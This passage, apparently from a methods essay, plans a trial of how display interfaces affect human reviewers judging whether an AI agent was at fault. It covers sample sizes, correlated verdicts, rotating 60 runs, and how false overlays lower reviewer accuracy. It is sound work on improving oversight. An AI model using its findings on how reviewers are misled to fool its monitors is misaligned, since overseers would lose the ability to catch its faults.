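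n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

So each group needs about 150 judgments. Microsoft's third study had 48 for each interface, which would give only a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting this improvement.

Those 150 judgments must be independent, and ten verdicts from one person are not. A careful reviewer will tend to get most of them right and a hasty one will tend to get most of them wrong. If each person gives m verdicts, and the correlation between two verdicts by the same person is ρ, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of

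1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten verdicts per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 283 judgments, which takes 29 reviewers, or 87 across the three displays.

The trial also needs enough different runs. Mather and Breivik criticize Caruso and colleagues for using a single clip in their football experiment. In the second study by Jones and colleagues, the body-camera effect appeared in only one of four encounters, so the conclusion of a single-encounter trial would have depended on which encounter it used. Mather and Breivik rotated their 60 incidents so that each appeared equally often in every condition and no official saw the same one twice. A display trial could rotate 60 runs in the same way, 30 with the agent at fault and 30 without, and show each reviewer five of each kind.

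The trial will collect the least data on false overlays. If one in five is false, the 29 people in the overlay group will judge only 58 runs with a false overlay. Comparing these with the 290 judgments by people who saw inputs alone is enough to detect a drop in accuracy of about 20 percentage points, or somewhat more after accounting for correlation between judgments by the same reviewer. Making two in five overlays false would lower this to about 15 points, but reviewers might notice and start to ignore the overlay, so the trial would no longer resemble normal use. It would be better to recruit more people for the overlay group. A team that can't afford this could drop the group that sees only actions, since the other two groups are enough to test the overlay.
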